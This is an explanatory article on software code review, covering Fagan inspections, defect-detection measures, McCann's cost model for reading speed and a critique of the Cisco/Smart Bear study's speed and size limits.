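# Review speed, reviewer load and defect detection in software code review

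## What code review is and how its thoroughness is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a software change, normally before it becomes part of the working program. Most large software organisations practise it in some form. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that at Google, which requires review, more than 25,000 developers made over 20,000 changes each working day. Organisations review code to catch mistakes, to keep the code readable and to make sure that more than one person knows how each part works. It is hard to establish how many mistakes a review catches, and research on hurried or overloaded reviewers relies on a few imperfect measures.

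### One small change, from submission to approval

Suppose an online shop decides to offer free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more. A programmer, called the author, adds a few lines to the file that calculates delivery charges. The new lines set the charge to zero if the order total is greater than 50. The author then submits them for review. A change is the set of added, altered and deleted lines that an author submits together. GitHub, a widely used site for storing code, calls it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff.

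A colleague, the reviewer, opens the change in a review tool. The tool highlights the differences between the old and new versions, so she can start with a few lines instead of reading the whole program. She notices that "greater than 50" excludes an order of exactly 50 euros and comments on that line. In a second comment, she suggests renaming the new threshold from "x" to something like "free delivery minimum", which would help the next person who reads the file. The author corrects both and sends a new version. The reviewer checks what has changed since the last version and approves it, and the change becomes part of the shop's program.

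A review round is one submission followed by one reading, so this change took two rounds. Google's process is the same, except that automatic checkers first look for mechanical faults, and the author sees the results before any colleague does. Sadowski and colleagues found that the median change there altered 24 lines and had one reviewer. More than 80 percent of changes needed at most one pass of corrections.

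### The Fagan inspection

Code review began as a much more formal process. Michael Fagan moved from hardware to software development in 1971. In hardware, he had assigned teams of engineers to examine designs before production, because a mistake in silicon meant scrapping the part. Fagan (2002), in *A History of Software Inspections*, recalls being ridiculed when he tried the same with programs at IBM. He published the method in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, which lists five operations. An IBM manual, *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), adds planning before them, and later writers usually describe this six-step version.

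The moderator, a trained programmer who preferably comes from an unrelated project, plans the inspection. Under NASA's *Instructional Handbook for Formal Inspections* (2013), the moderator meets the author, decides whether the work is ready and considers its size. At the overview, the designer explains the work to the whole team. Fagan thought this step was unnecessary for code if the team had already inspected the design. During preparation, each participant studies the material alone until they understand it.

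The next step is the meeting, typically of four people: the moderator, the designer, the programmer who wrote the code and a tester. A reader, usually the programmer, paraphrases the code aloud and covers every branch at least once. When someone spots an error, the moderator records its type and severity, and the reading continues. Nobody is supposed to work out a repair because, according to Fagan, a team finds markedly fewer defects when it has even one other objective. In rework, the programmer fixes every recorded error. In follow-up, the moderator checks the fixes, and if rework has changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Fagan estimated that the whole process takes a team of four 90 to 100 person-hours on systems software, and he recommended how many lines the team should cover in an hour.

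### Review by tool

Many organisations would not put that much effort into inspections. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) reports complaints about how long inspections took and how hard it was to get people into one room. In an earlier study by Lawrence Votta, scheduling alone wasted a fifth of the calendar time. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) cites several studies in which inspection meetings did not improve defect finding and one in which they did.

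In open-source projects, authors instead posted changes to a mailing list, and whoever knew that part of the code replied when they had time. Web-based tools later put the changed lines, the comments and the approval on one screen, and companies adopted the same approach. NASA still recommends peer reviews or formal inspections for software that safety or mission success depends on.

The lighter process dropped the paperwork as well as the meeting. A Fagan inspection produces a form listing classified errors, lines covered and hours spent, whereas a review tool stores comments and timestamps. Rigby and colleagues had no defect records for the open-source projects they studied, so they counted "issues", which include questions and false alarms. Much of the modern evidence has this weakness.

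### Two kinds of speed

"Review speed" can mean either review rate, the number of lines a reviewer reads per hour of reviewing, or turnaround time, the calendar time from submission of a change to its approval or rejection. Most of the turnaround time may be waiting, so it doesn't show how fast the reviewer read. A reviewer might leave a change overnight and then spend five minutes on it, or start at once and study it for an hour.

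The published figures for whole companies are mostly turnaround times. Sadowski and colleagues give a median of under 4 hours at Google, and quote 14.7 to 19.8 hours for three Microsoft projects. These times don't show which company's reviewers read more carefully. In the same study, the median Google reviewer handles about four changes a week and spends 2.6 hours on them. Dividing these medians suggests, roughly, well under an hour of attention per change. If a company halves its turnaround time, that figure alone doesn't show whether it cut the waiting or the reading.

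### Four measures and one invented review

Suppose a 200-line change contains ten defects, a total we know only because the example is invented. One reviewer reads it in 30 minutes and finds four of them. The last column shows the result if the same reviewer had instead rushed through it in 15 minutes and found three.

| Measure | Calculation | 30-minute reading | 15-minute reading |
|---|---|---|---|
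| Review rate | lines ÷ hours | 400 lines per hour | 800 lines per hour |
| Detection effectiveness (yield) | defects found ÷ defects present | 40% | 30% |
| Defects found per hour | defects found ÷ hours | 8 | 12 |
| Observed defect density | defects found ÷ thousands of lines (KLOC) | 20 per KLOC | 15 per KLOC |

The hurried review misses more defects but finds more per hour. Defects found per hour equals the review rate, in thousands of lines per hour, multiplied by the observed density, in defects per thousand lines (0.4 × 20 = 8), so reading faster raises the figure unless the density falls at least in proportion. A manager who rewards defects found per hour may therefore encourage reviewers to rush.

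A low observed density can mean either clean code or a careless reader, because observed density equals the actual density multiplied by the effectiveness of the review (here, 50 defects per KLOC × 40 percent). Only detection effectiveness measures the share of defects the review caught, which is what most people want to know.

The number of defects found per hour also depends on whether a study uses elapsed hours or person-hours. When four inspectors meet for half an hour, they use two person-hours, so their rate per elapsed hour is four times their rate per person-hour.

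### The missing denominator

Fagan defined error detection efficiency as the number of errors an inspection finds, divided by the total number in the product before the inspection, times 100. The errors found can be counted, but the total is unknown, so researchers use several substitutes for it.

The cleanest way to measure a review's thoroughness is to seed the code with a known number of defects, give it to reviewers and count how many they find. If they find nine out of twenty, the detection rate is 45 percent. However, planted defects may be easier or harder to see than natural ones, and people in an experiment know that there is something to find.

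Outside the laboratory, researchers usually estimate the total number of defects by adding those found later to those found in review. Fagan's best-known figure comes from a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found another 8 per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none, so the inspections found 38 of the 46 known errors per thousand, or 82 percent. This is an upper limit, because errors may have remained in parts of the program that nobody exercised in those months. Another four per thousand would lower the share to 76 percent. The figure also combines the results of two inspections, which people who quote it tend to leave out. For a piece of systems software at IBM, Fagan put the combined share at about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

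Defects reported after release matter most to users, but there are often too few to support a comparison. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) describes a project of 22,444 lines in which in-house testing found 110 defects and users reported two. One more user report would have raised the post-release count by half. That count also depends on how many people use the product and whether they report the defects they find.

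The revert rate, the share of accepted changes that developers later undo, is quicker to collect because any version-control system holds the data. It is a rough measure of review thoroughness, since teams also undo sound changes when plans shift, and they fix many faulty ones with a further change instead of reverting them.

A statistical method called capture-recapture can estimate how many defects reviewers missed. Biologists use it to count fish by marking a first catch and seeing how many marked ones reappear in a second. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date its use on inspections to 1992. Suppose one reviewer finds six defects, a second working independently finds four, and three are common to both. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defects. If that reviewer finds half of all defects, the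 four are half of a total of eight. The pair have found seven, so one remains. Some defects are easier to see than others, and both reviewers find the easy ones, so the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The method can't be used with a single reviewer, as at Google, because there is no overlap to measure.

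### What reviews find

So far "defect" has stood for anything wrong with the code. In the shop example the reviewer raised two points, a condition that would have charged some customers wrongly and an unhelpful name. Some studies would count both as defects, while others would count only the first.

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied how review findings divide between functional and evolvability defects. They defined a functional defect as one that could make the program fail when it runs, and an evolvability defect, which others call a maintainability defect, as one that makes the code harder to understand or modify, or less compliant with standards. They analyzed nine reviews that Mäntylä attended and recorded at a company that makes engineering-design software, and 23 reviews by students on a university course. The company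 reviews produced 388 findings and the student reviews 371. About 75 percent of the findings did not affect the software's visible behavior. Functional defects made up about 20 percent of the findings in the company and 13 percent among the students, and the rest were false alarms.

The study is limited to one company, and Mäntylä sorted the findings, though Lassenius re-sorted 95 of them and agreed on 82 percent. Developers had also tested their code before review, which removes some functional defects, so the proportion of functional defects may well differ where reviewers see untested code. Doubtful cases were classed as functional, which has the opposite effect of raising that proportion.

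Later studies of quite different software found a similar split. Beller and colleagues classified over 1,400 changes made during review in two open-source projects and found that between 69 and 81 percent concerned maintainability. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 review comments from Microsoft. Only 14 percent dealt with defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29 percent proposed code improvements. Many of the others were questions and answers about the purpose of the change. Yet 44 percent of the programmers they surveyed ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing.

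These proportions describe human reviewers. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit to which developers had replied. They found that the comments tended to be about functional concerns and that developers rejected 56 percent of the comments.

The split changes how to read any defect count. Mäntylä and Lassenius found three meanings of "defect" in the literature: a fault that produces a failure, any incorrect code, and any departure from quality that the reviewers agree on. Suppose only one of the four defects found in the 200-line change, and four of the ten present, could make the program misbehave. Under the first definition, the same 30-minute reading would have an effectiveness of 25 percent instead of 40, and an observed density of 5 defects per KLOC instead of 20.

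A worse distortion arises when a study mixes the definitions. Tests, user reports and reverts reveal functional defects but hardly ever a bad name or a tangled structure. If a review finds 40 defects, 10 of them functional, and later tests find 10 more functional defects, the review caught 80 percent of all the defects found (40 of 50) but only 50 percent of the functional ones (10 of 20). This may have distorted Fagan's own figures. He defined an error as a condition that causes malfunction or prevents a specified result, but the sample error list in his 1976 paper includes both a wrong variable in a calculation and an introductory comment that "needs expansion". If the Aetna inspectors kept their lists in the same way, part of the 82 percent consists of findings that no later test could have made.

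## How reading speed affects the share of defects found

Fagan's 1976 paper on the Aetna program also gave reading speeds that managers and lecturers have quoted ever since. For code, he allowed 125 lines an hour for each inspector's preparation and 150 for the meeting. For detailed designs, he allowed 100 and 130. Engineers at Bell Labs and Lockheed Martin later tried to find out how the share of defects found changes as inspectors read faster.

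### Fagan's planning figures

Fagan offered the rates for scheduling. *Inspections in Application Development* reprints them as an estimating table and gives an example in which a 300-line module, at 150 lines an hour, needs a two-hour meeting. Fagan called the rates conservative and limited them to systems programming, meaning operating systems and similar software. He expected each project to replace them with rates from its own records. His paper doesn't compare teams that read at 125 lines an hour with teams that read at 250, so it gives no evidence that faster teams missed more defects.

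People who repeated the figures often dropped these qualifications. A lecture slide from the University of Washington, *Inspection rate*, gives 125 statements an hour for preparation and 90 to 125 for the meeting, without specifying the kind of software.

Aetna's inspectors found 82 percent of the known errors while working at roughly four to six times the systems rates, which is evidence against treating those rates as limits. They read 709 lines an hour in preparation and covered 539 an hour in meetings. An insurance program is presumably easier to follow than part of an operating system.

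Inspectors on an IBM application project of about 6,250 statements, described in an appendix to the manual, read code far more slowly, at 125 lines an hour in preparation and 225 in meetings. Inspections of design and code found 136 major errors, testing found another 52, and the first six months of use found none. The inspections therefore caught 72 percent of major errors, a lower share than Aetna's, but the share rises to 90 percent, higher than Aetna's, if the 313 minor errors the inspectors recorded also count. Because the result depends on what each team recorded as an error, comparing the two projects can't settle whether slow reading helps.

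### The Bell Labs inspections

A fairer test compares many inspections within one organization and follows the inspected code into testing. AT&T Bell Laboratories had the records to do this. Its developers had inspected code for the 5ESS, a digital telephone exchange with millions of lines of software, mostly in C, since 1983. *Code Inspection Management Using Statistical Control Limits* (1987) and *Using Statistical Techniques to Improve the Code Inspection Process* (1989) both analyze more than 900 of these inspections to examine how long inspectors should prepare, how fast they should go through the code and how the density of errors found varies between inspections. The two papers appear to use the same records, so the later one doesn't independently confirm the earlier.

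*A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) combined data from several hundred inspections with the results of later testing to estimate how many defects the inspections had missed. The model relates inspection effectiveness to the effort spent per thousand lines of code, excluding comments. This measure is the inverse of reading speed, so an inspector who spends eight hours on a thousand lines reads 125 lines an hour. Bell Labs used the model to set guidelines for both preparation effort and inspection rate.

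The model also let a team estimate how many errors remained after an inspection. *A Code Inspection Model* points out that the density of errors found can't show this by itself. Suppose inspectors find 12 errors in a thousand lines. If the model predicts that their effort catches 60 percent, the code held 20 errors and 8 remain. If they hurried and the model predicts only 30 percent, the code held 40 and 28 remain, so the team has good reason to inspect it again before testing. Fagan had made the same kind of estimate using a single percentage for all inspections, whereas the Bell Labs model lets the percentage vary with effort. However, the model counts only the hours people log, so eight hours of distracted preparation count the same as eight hours of concentration.

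*Statistical Quality Control Applied to Code Inspections* (Christenson, Huang and Lamperez, 1990) describes how the 5ESS project monitored its inspections with control charts. A control chart plots a measure, such as preparation effort, for each inspection in turn and marks the range expected from past inspections. When a point falls outside the range, someone looks into why. An inspection with very little preparation would stand out even if it had found a reasonable number of errors.

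*Statistical Quality Control Applied to Code Inspections* reports that the density of coding errors found in later phases fell with each release, and attributes the decline to better inspections. But the project had also trained all its developers, and they gained experience with every release, so the decline is weak evidence about the effect of reading speed.

### McCann's cost model

Robert McCann, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, studied how fast inspectors should read to minimise the combined cost of inspection and testing. He published his answer in CrossTalk (2001), a journal of defence software engineering, and extended it in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?* (2004).

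McCann took several large components of one project and compared the average effectiveness of each component's inspections with their average preparation rate, R. The points lay close to a straight line:

effectiveness = 1 − |m|R

The slope of the line, m, is negative, and |m| is its absolute value. In McCann's example |m| is 0.00075, so each additional 100 lines an hour lowers effectiveness by 7.5 percentage points. On that line, effectiveness is 92.5 percent at 100 lines an hour and 70 percent at 400.

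The line accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each point is an average over a whole component, which hides the differences between individual inspections. There were also few points. The critical value in McCann's significance test, 2.3646, corresponds to seven degrees of freedom, which implies eight or nine components. McCann altered the data in the first article and simulated them in the second because the originals were confidential. He says this doesn't change the conclusions, but outsiders can't check the slope.

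The cost function adds up the hours that an organisation spends on inspecting, testing and repairing a piece of code:

Tc = Ci + Cr + D·S/R + I·S·[Wri·(1 − |m|R) + Tr·Er·|m|R]

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Tc | Total cost, in person-hours | calculated |
| Ci | Fixed overhead of an inspection | 2 hours |
| Cr | Fixed overhead of a round of regression tests, which check that repairs have broken nothing else | 0 hours |
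| D | Hours of preparation and meeting together, per hour of preparation | 4 |
| S | Lines inspected | 200 |
| R | Preparation rate, in lines per person-hour | to be found |
| Wri | Hours to repair a defect found by inspection | 4 hours |
| I | Discoverable defects per line | 0.040 |
| m | Slope of the effectiveness line | −0.00075 |
| Tr | Hours of repair and regression testing per defect found in testing | 20 hours |
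| Er | Share of the remaining testable defects that testing finds | 1.0 |

The term D·S/R is the time spent preparing and meeting, which shrinks as people read faster. I·S is the number of discoverable defects in the code. The expression in square brackets is the average time needed to repair one of them. Wri applies to the share that the inspection finds, and Tr·Er to the share that it misses, which grows with reading speed. Each missed defect requires a test repair instead of an inspection repair, which adds Tr·Er − Wri, or 16 hours in the example.

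At the cheapest rate, a small change in R leaves the total cost unchanged. To find it, McCann differentiates the cost with respect to R and sets the result to zero:

−D·S/R² + (Tr·Er − Wri)·I·S·|m| = 0

S appears in both terms and cancels, so the answer doesn't depend on how much code there is. Solving for R gives the cheapest rate, R*:

R* = √[D ÷ (I·|m|·(Tr·Er − Wri))]

With the example values, this rate is the square root of 4 ÷ (0.040 × 0.00075 × 16), or about 91 lines per person-hour. The second derivative, 2D·S/R³, is positive, so this is a minimum. Effectiveness at this rate is 93 percent.

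For a thousand lines read at R lines an hour, the time that varies with speed is 4,000/R hours for preparation and meetings plus 0.48R hours for repairing missed defects. The total is lowest at about 91 lines an hour, where each part takes about 44 hours. At 300 lines an hour, preparation and meetings take only 13 hours, but repairing missed defects takes 144, so the total is about 70 hours above the minimum. Reading too slowly also raises the total. At 30 lines an hour, repairs take only about 14 hours, but preparation and meetings take 133.

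### How repair costs change the cheapest rate

Inspectors should read more slowly if defects take longer to repair after testing. McCann estimates that Tr rises to about 40 hours once later rounds of release testing are included. The net penalty then grows from 16 to 36 hours, and the reading rate that minimizes total hours falls from 91 to 61 lines an hour. This rate varies inversely with the square root of the penalty, so quadrupling the penalty halves the rate. Higher defect density has the same effect, since the formula multiplies the density, I, by the penalty.

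McCann's second article also counts defects that customers find. Suppose that testing catches 90 percent of the missed defects, which take 20 hours of work each, and that customers report the remaining 10 percent, which take 200 hours each. These figures are invented, but the calculation follows McCann's. A missed defect then takes 38 hours on average, and the reading rate that minimizes total hours drops to about 63 lines an hour. A few failures that take very long to deal with can therefore justify much slower reading, even where testing is good.

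The formula gives no cheapest reading rate if repairing a defect found in testing costs no more than repairing one found in inspection. The penalty is then zero or negative, so the cost keeps falling as people read faster. For such code, the case for careful reading has to rest on something other than repair costs.

McCann also calculates that inspecting 200 lines of code saves at least as much time as it takes at any rate between about 6 and 1,306 lines an hour. At the upper limit, inspectors would find only 2 percent of the defects, based on the trend line, but this would still save enough repair time to make up for the few hours of inspection. A manager who asks only whether reviews save as much time as they take could therefore accept reviews that miss nearly all the defects.

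The line is also unreliable at that upper limit. It puts effectiveness at zero at about 1,330 lines an hour and below zero at faster rates. An inspection can't find fewer than zero defects, so the real curve must flatten before that point. At the other end, the line implies that infinitely slow reading would find every defect, but an inspector who doesn't know how another part of the system behaves may miss an error that depends on it, however long they look. McCann warns against using the line near either end and recommends fitting a curve there if there are enough data.

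### Different lines and different hours

Fagan's recommended 125 lines an hour and McCann's cheapest rate of 91 count hours differently. Fagan's figure is the speed of each inspector, so four inspectors preparing at that speed use 32 person-hours per thousand lines, or about 31 lines per person-hour. McCann defines total preparation time as code size divided by rate (S/R), so the rate already includes everyone's hours. If four people prepared equally at McCann's rate, each would read about 365 lines an hour, nearly three times as fast as Fagan recommended.

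Including meetings narrows the gap. McCann's D of 4 implies three person-hours of meeting for every hour of preparation, for a total of 44 person-hours per thousand lines. Fagan's rates, with four people, give 59. The rate of 91 lines an hour comes from a process in which a meeting follows preparation, so it does not carry over directly as a speed limit for a lone reviewer with no meeting.

The lines differ too:

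| Source | Software | Language | What counts as a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan's planning rates | IBM systems software | PL/S and Assembler | An instruction or declaration, without comments |
| Fagan's Aetna case | Insurance application | COBOL | The same |
| Bell Labs | Telephone exchange | Mostly C | A source line, without comments |
| McCann | Confidential Lockheed Martin project | Undisclosed | A physical line, without comments or blank lines |

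PL/S was IBM's in-house language for systems software. Fagan's systems inspectors read more slowly, even though a line of Assembler usually corresponds to a single machine instruction and a line of COBOL or C can do the work of several. Their code was probably harder to reason about. For example, inspectors using his checklist for systems designs had to check whether an interruption could corrupt a queue while the program was changing it, which few insurance programmers had to worry about.

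Code layout also affects measured reading speed. A statement spread over three physical lines counts once under Fagan's rule and three times under McCann's, so the same reading can appear three times as fast. Fagan also counted an instruction that calls a macro (a stored block of code) only once, however much code it stood for. McCann notes that any measure of size works if people use it consistently. That is true within a project, where the slope and the speed share a unit, but it doesn't show how to convert a speed limit from one project for use in another. GitHub's line counts include comments and blank lines, which is another difference when people apply the old rates to pull requests.

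### A cliff or a steady decline

A speed limit makes most sense if reviewers find nearly everything they are going to find below a certain speed and much less just above it. If the share of defects found falls steadily as speed rises, a limit is a compromise between reviewing time and thoroughness, and reviewers just under it find only slightly more than those just over it.

A simple search model, which is an illustration and not a finding, shows what a decline without a cliff might look like. Suppose that a reviewer looks at every line for the same length of time, and that each additional second gives the same chance of noticing a defect not yet noticed. Then:

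share found = 1 − exp(−k/v)

Here v is the review rate, exp is the exponential function, and k is a constant that is larger when defects are easier to see. If a reviewer finds half the defects at 200 lines an hour, k is about 139. At 400 lines an hour, each line gets half as much time, so the reviewer misses 71 percent of the defects (the square root of one half) and finds 29 percent.

| Lines per hour | McCann's line | Search model |
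|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 94% |
| 100 | 93% | 75% |
| 200 | 85% | 50% |
| 400 | 70% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 13% |

The starting point of 50 percent at 200 lines an hour is arbitrary, and McCann's rates count the whole team's hours, so only the shapes of the two graphs are worth comparing. McCann's line falls by the same amount for every additional 100 lines an hour. The search model's detection rate falls 25 percentage points between 100 and 200 lines an hour but only 16 between 400 and 1,000. In that model, most of the loss occurs at speeds that many people would call careful.

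In the search model, a reviewer also gains little by reading faster. If the code has 50 defects per thousand lines, the reviewer finds 5 defects an hour at 200 lines an hour and about 6.5 at 1,000. Reading five times as fast raises the number of defects found per hour by less than a third, but it also raises the share missed from 50 to 87 percent.

Defects vary in difficulty, so the share found changes less with reading speed than it would if all defects were equally hard to find. Suppose that half the defects are easy and half are hard, and that at 200 lines an hour a reviewer finds 80 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones. The overall share is still 50 percent. At 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer finds 16 percent, compared with 13 percent if all defects were equally difficult, because easy defects can still be spotted at that speed. At 50 lines an hour, the reviewer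 finds 79 percent instead of 94, because many of the hard defects are missed even when reading slowly.

McCann's data fit either a steady decline or a sudden drop at a particular speed. If every inspection above 300 lines an hour failed badly and every slower one succeeded, a component whose inspections averaged 200 lines an hour would include a few failures, and one that averaged 300 would include many more. The component averages would then decline gradually with speed, even though each inspection had either succeeded or failed.

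Data on individual inspections are better suited to the question. *Using multiple adaptive regression splines to support decision making in code inspections* (2004) analyzed more than 230 inspections. Because the shape of the relation between speed and effectiveness isn't known in advance, the study used a method that joins straight line segments and sets the bends to fit the data. The result can be a sudden drop, a steady slope or something in between. The study reports complex trends and interactions, so the effect of one factor can depend on another, which counts against a single speed limit for all reviews.

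Aetna's result also counts against a fixed speed limit. Its inspection meetings covered 539 lines an hour, faster than both Fagan's rates and the limit of 500 that CMCrossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever* recommends. Even if later use had exposed many more errors, the inspections would still have caught well over half. For the search model to reproduce Aetna's 82 percent at that speed, k must be about 920, more than six times the value in the table. If k can vary that much with the code and the people reading it, a speed that is safe for one team may be much too fast for another.

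On this evidence, a steady decline in the share of defects found as reading speed rises is more plausible than a sudden drop at any particular speed. The steepness of the decline is uncertain and probably differs between kinds of code. Limits such as 125 or 500 lines an hour may still help a team notice that it is hurrying.

Even a well-measured decline in the share of defects found at higher reading speeds would not show that speed was the cause, because inspectors largely set their own pace in ordinary work. They may slow down because they have already found errors, or speed up because the code is simple. Careful inspectors may also read slowly but find more defects for reasons other than their pace. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) tried to separate the effect of review rate from such influences in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*.

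## The Cisco study of change size, speed and session length

The limits that programmers quote most often, including the 500 lines an hour that Aetna's inspectors exceeded, come from a study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006. Smart Bear ran the study on Cisco developers who were using Code Collaborator, a review tool that it sold. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, summarised the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* and gave more detail in a free book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*.

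### How Smart Bear collected the data

For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's software for audio and video conferences, before it was added to the shared code. They held no review meetings. Their review tool recorded the number of lines under review, the person-hours spent and the defects reviewers logged. The data cover 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

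*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* (Conley, 2009) describes the book's chapter on the study. The defect logs were unreliable, so Smart Bear drew a random sample of 300 reviews and counted defects by reading the discussions. A defect meant any code change that would not have happened without the review, so improving a name counted as much as fixing a calculation. In 61 percent of the sampled reviews, nobody found a defect. In the rest, defect density was spread evenly between 10 and 130 defects per thousand lines, and the average was 32. The findings about defects are therefore based on 300 reviews, only about 117 of which found any.

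Smart Bear drew three limits from the study:

| Subject | Advice | Reported finding |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change | Under 200 lines at a time, never over 400 | Below 200 lines, observed density is often several times the average |
| Review rate | Under 300 lines an hour is best, under 500 is acceptable | Above 450 lines an hour, observed density is below average in 87 percent of reviews |
| Length of session | Under 60 minutes, never over 90 | Detection rates fall steeply after that |

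Smart Bear had a commercial interest in the results. Its white paper for customers, *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, says that reviews with a tool find as many bugs as formal inspections in a fifth of the time. But nobody formally inspected the MeetingPlace code for comparison, as the book itself concedes. MacIver (2016), in *Review of a book that reviews (code) reviewing*, thought the authors had an agenda but found their case reasonably convincing.

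### The 87 percent figure

Most reviews in this sample fell below the average at any speed, which makes the 87 percent figure for fast reviews less dramatic. The 61 percent of reviews that found nothing were all below average. If the others were spread evenly from 10 to 130 defects per thousand lines, about 7 percent of all reviews lay between 10 and the average of 32. Roughly 68 percent of all reviews were then below average, so the share was about 19 percentage points higher among fast reviews. The difference would have been 37 points if half of all reviews had fallen below average.

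In the AgileConnection article, Cohen advises reviewing no faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour, and concludes that above 1,000 the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. He bases this advice on a chart of observed defect density against speed, which would slope downward even if reviewers never lost concentration.

### The ratio problem

According to the passages that Conley quotes, 94 percent of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour regardless of the size of the change. The book describes the rate as constant and tells readers to expect about 15 an hour. Suppose that a reviewer really does find a constant number of defects per hour, h, while reading v lines an hour. Then:

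observed density = 1,000 × h ÷ v

The density is inversely proportional to the review speed, even though every hour of reviewing is equally productive. The table shows this for 1,000 lines that contain 100 defects, with h set to 15.

| Lines per hour | Hours spent | Defects found | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 75 | 25% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 62.5% |
| 800 | 1.25 | 18.8 | 81% |
| 1,600 | 0.63 | 9.4 | 91% |

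A fast reader still misses far more defects in the same code because they spend less time on it. The ratio problem therefore invalidates the argument for a speed threshold, but not the argument for slowing down. Each doubling of speed halves the number of defects found, with no sudden change at 400 or 500 lines an hour. On an ordinary chart, the curve drops steeply and then flattens, so it seems to have a bend, but where the bend appears depends on the chart's scale.

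The same arithmetic nearly reproduces Smart Bear's boundary. If reviewers find a constant 15 defects an hour, observed density equals the sample average of 32 defects per thousand lines at a speed of 469 lines an hour (15 ÷ 0.032). Slower reviewers would be above average and faster ones below. The book reports almost exactly this pattern, with reviewers above average when slower than 400 lines an hour and mostly below it when faster than 450. The boundary may therefore be only the speed at which a smooth curve crosses the average.

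If reviewers stopped noticing defects above a certain speed, they would find fewer per hour beyond it. A constant hourly rate would mean that Smart Bear saw no such drop, but the evidence that the rate is constant is weak. Reviews that found nothing have a rate of zero, so they account for 61 of the 94 percentage points if both figures come from the same sample. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020) also describes the hourly rate in the data as starting to fall once a change exceeds 300 lines.

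A milder version of the problem remains even if the rate varies, because review speed and defect density are both calculated from the number of lines. Suppose two half-hour reviews find five defects each, one in 100 lines and the other in 500. The first appears on the chart at 200 lines an hour and 50 defects per thousand lines, and the second at 1,000 lines an hour and 10 defects per thousand lines. If the longer change was mostly simple code with only five defects, its reviewer missed nothing, but there is no way to tell that reviewer from a careless one using the Cisco data.

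In about 15 percent of the reviews Smart Bear studied, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change. The observed defect density in these reviews never exceeded 30 per thousand lines and was most often zero. This could mean either that the authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that the notes had made the reviewers less careful. Cohen's team read 300 such reviews and preferred the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised points about other parts of the code. Conley leaned towards the second, and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines, which the book doesn't report.

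### Koopman's objection

Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University writes about embedded software, which runs inside devices such as cars. Koopman (2012) agrees with most of Smart Bear's advice but considers its limit of 300 to 500 lines an hour too high "by a factor of 2 or so". He recommends reviewing 100 to 200 lines an hour for 60 to 120 minutes. He argues that a tool may let people go faster, but that the defects they miss cost more than the time they save. He also thinks reviewers lose a good deal by skipping the meeting.

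Koopman refers to data he has seen but doesn't present them, so his figure is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. It agrees with Fagan's 125 lines an hour for systems software. Koopman and Smart Bear could also both be right about their own kinds of code, because in McCann's cost formula the review speed with the lowest total cost halves when missed defects cost four times as much. A fault in a car's control unit could easily cost four times as much to fix as one in conferencing software.

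### The size limit

Cohen attributes the lower defect density in large changes to reviewers giving each file less attention, because they won't spend weeks on one change. If so, they should have read large changes faster, but the study found no clear relation between change size and reading speed.

Some of the pattern is again arithmetic. One defect found in a 20-line change gives a density of 50 per thousand lines, which is already above average. A 400-line change is above average only if reviewers find at least 13 defects, which takes most of an hour at 15 an hour. Very high densities will therefore cluster among small changes. This can explain why some small reviews had several times the average density, but not why the average fell as changes grew. That fall must mean that reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in large changes, or that large changes had fewer defects per line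 to begin with.

It is also unclear which lines count towards the 200. MacIver couldn't tell whether the book meant lines added or the length of the whole diff, and guessed it meant lines added. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Cohen said that for code review it is important to count all lines in a file, including comments and blank lines. Dividing 3.2 million lines by 2,500 reviews gives an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the supposed maximum. Either a few of Cisco's changes were enormous, or the tool counted unchanged code around the edits. In the second case, 200 lines in the study might correspond to far fewer changed lines on GitHub.

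Most changes in modern review are well below the size limit, however one counts. Sadowski and colleagues found a median of 24 lines at Google. At the speed limit, a reviewer needs only three to five minutes for a change of that size, so Smart Bear's advice to spend at least five minutes even on a single line is the stricter rule. Size limits matter more for large changes, which are a minority but can become more common. *We 3.5x’d Our Pull Requests with AI* reports that one team's median change grew from 66 lines to 210 after it adopted AI tools, and its average from 232 to 817, so more than half of its changes then exceeded 200 lines.

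Later research partly supports the size limit. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) relates pull request size to latent bugs, meaning bugs that get past review, a measure closer to what users care about than the density of defects found. Large pull requests were vulnerable, but very small ones weren't the safest, possibly because a tiny change shows the reviewer too little of the surrounding code to judge its effects. The study suggests treating size as a warning sign and advises against a universal ideal such as exactly ten files.

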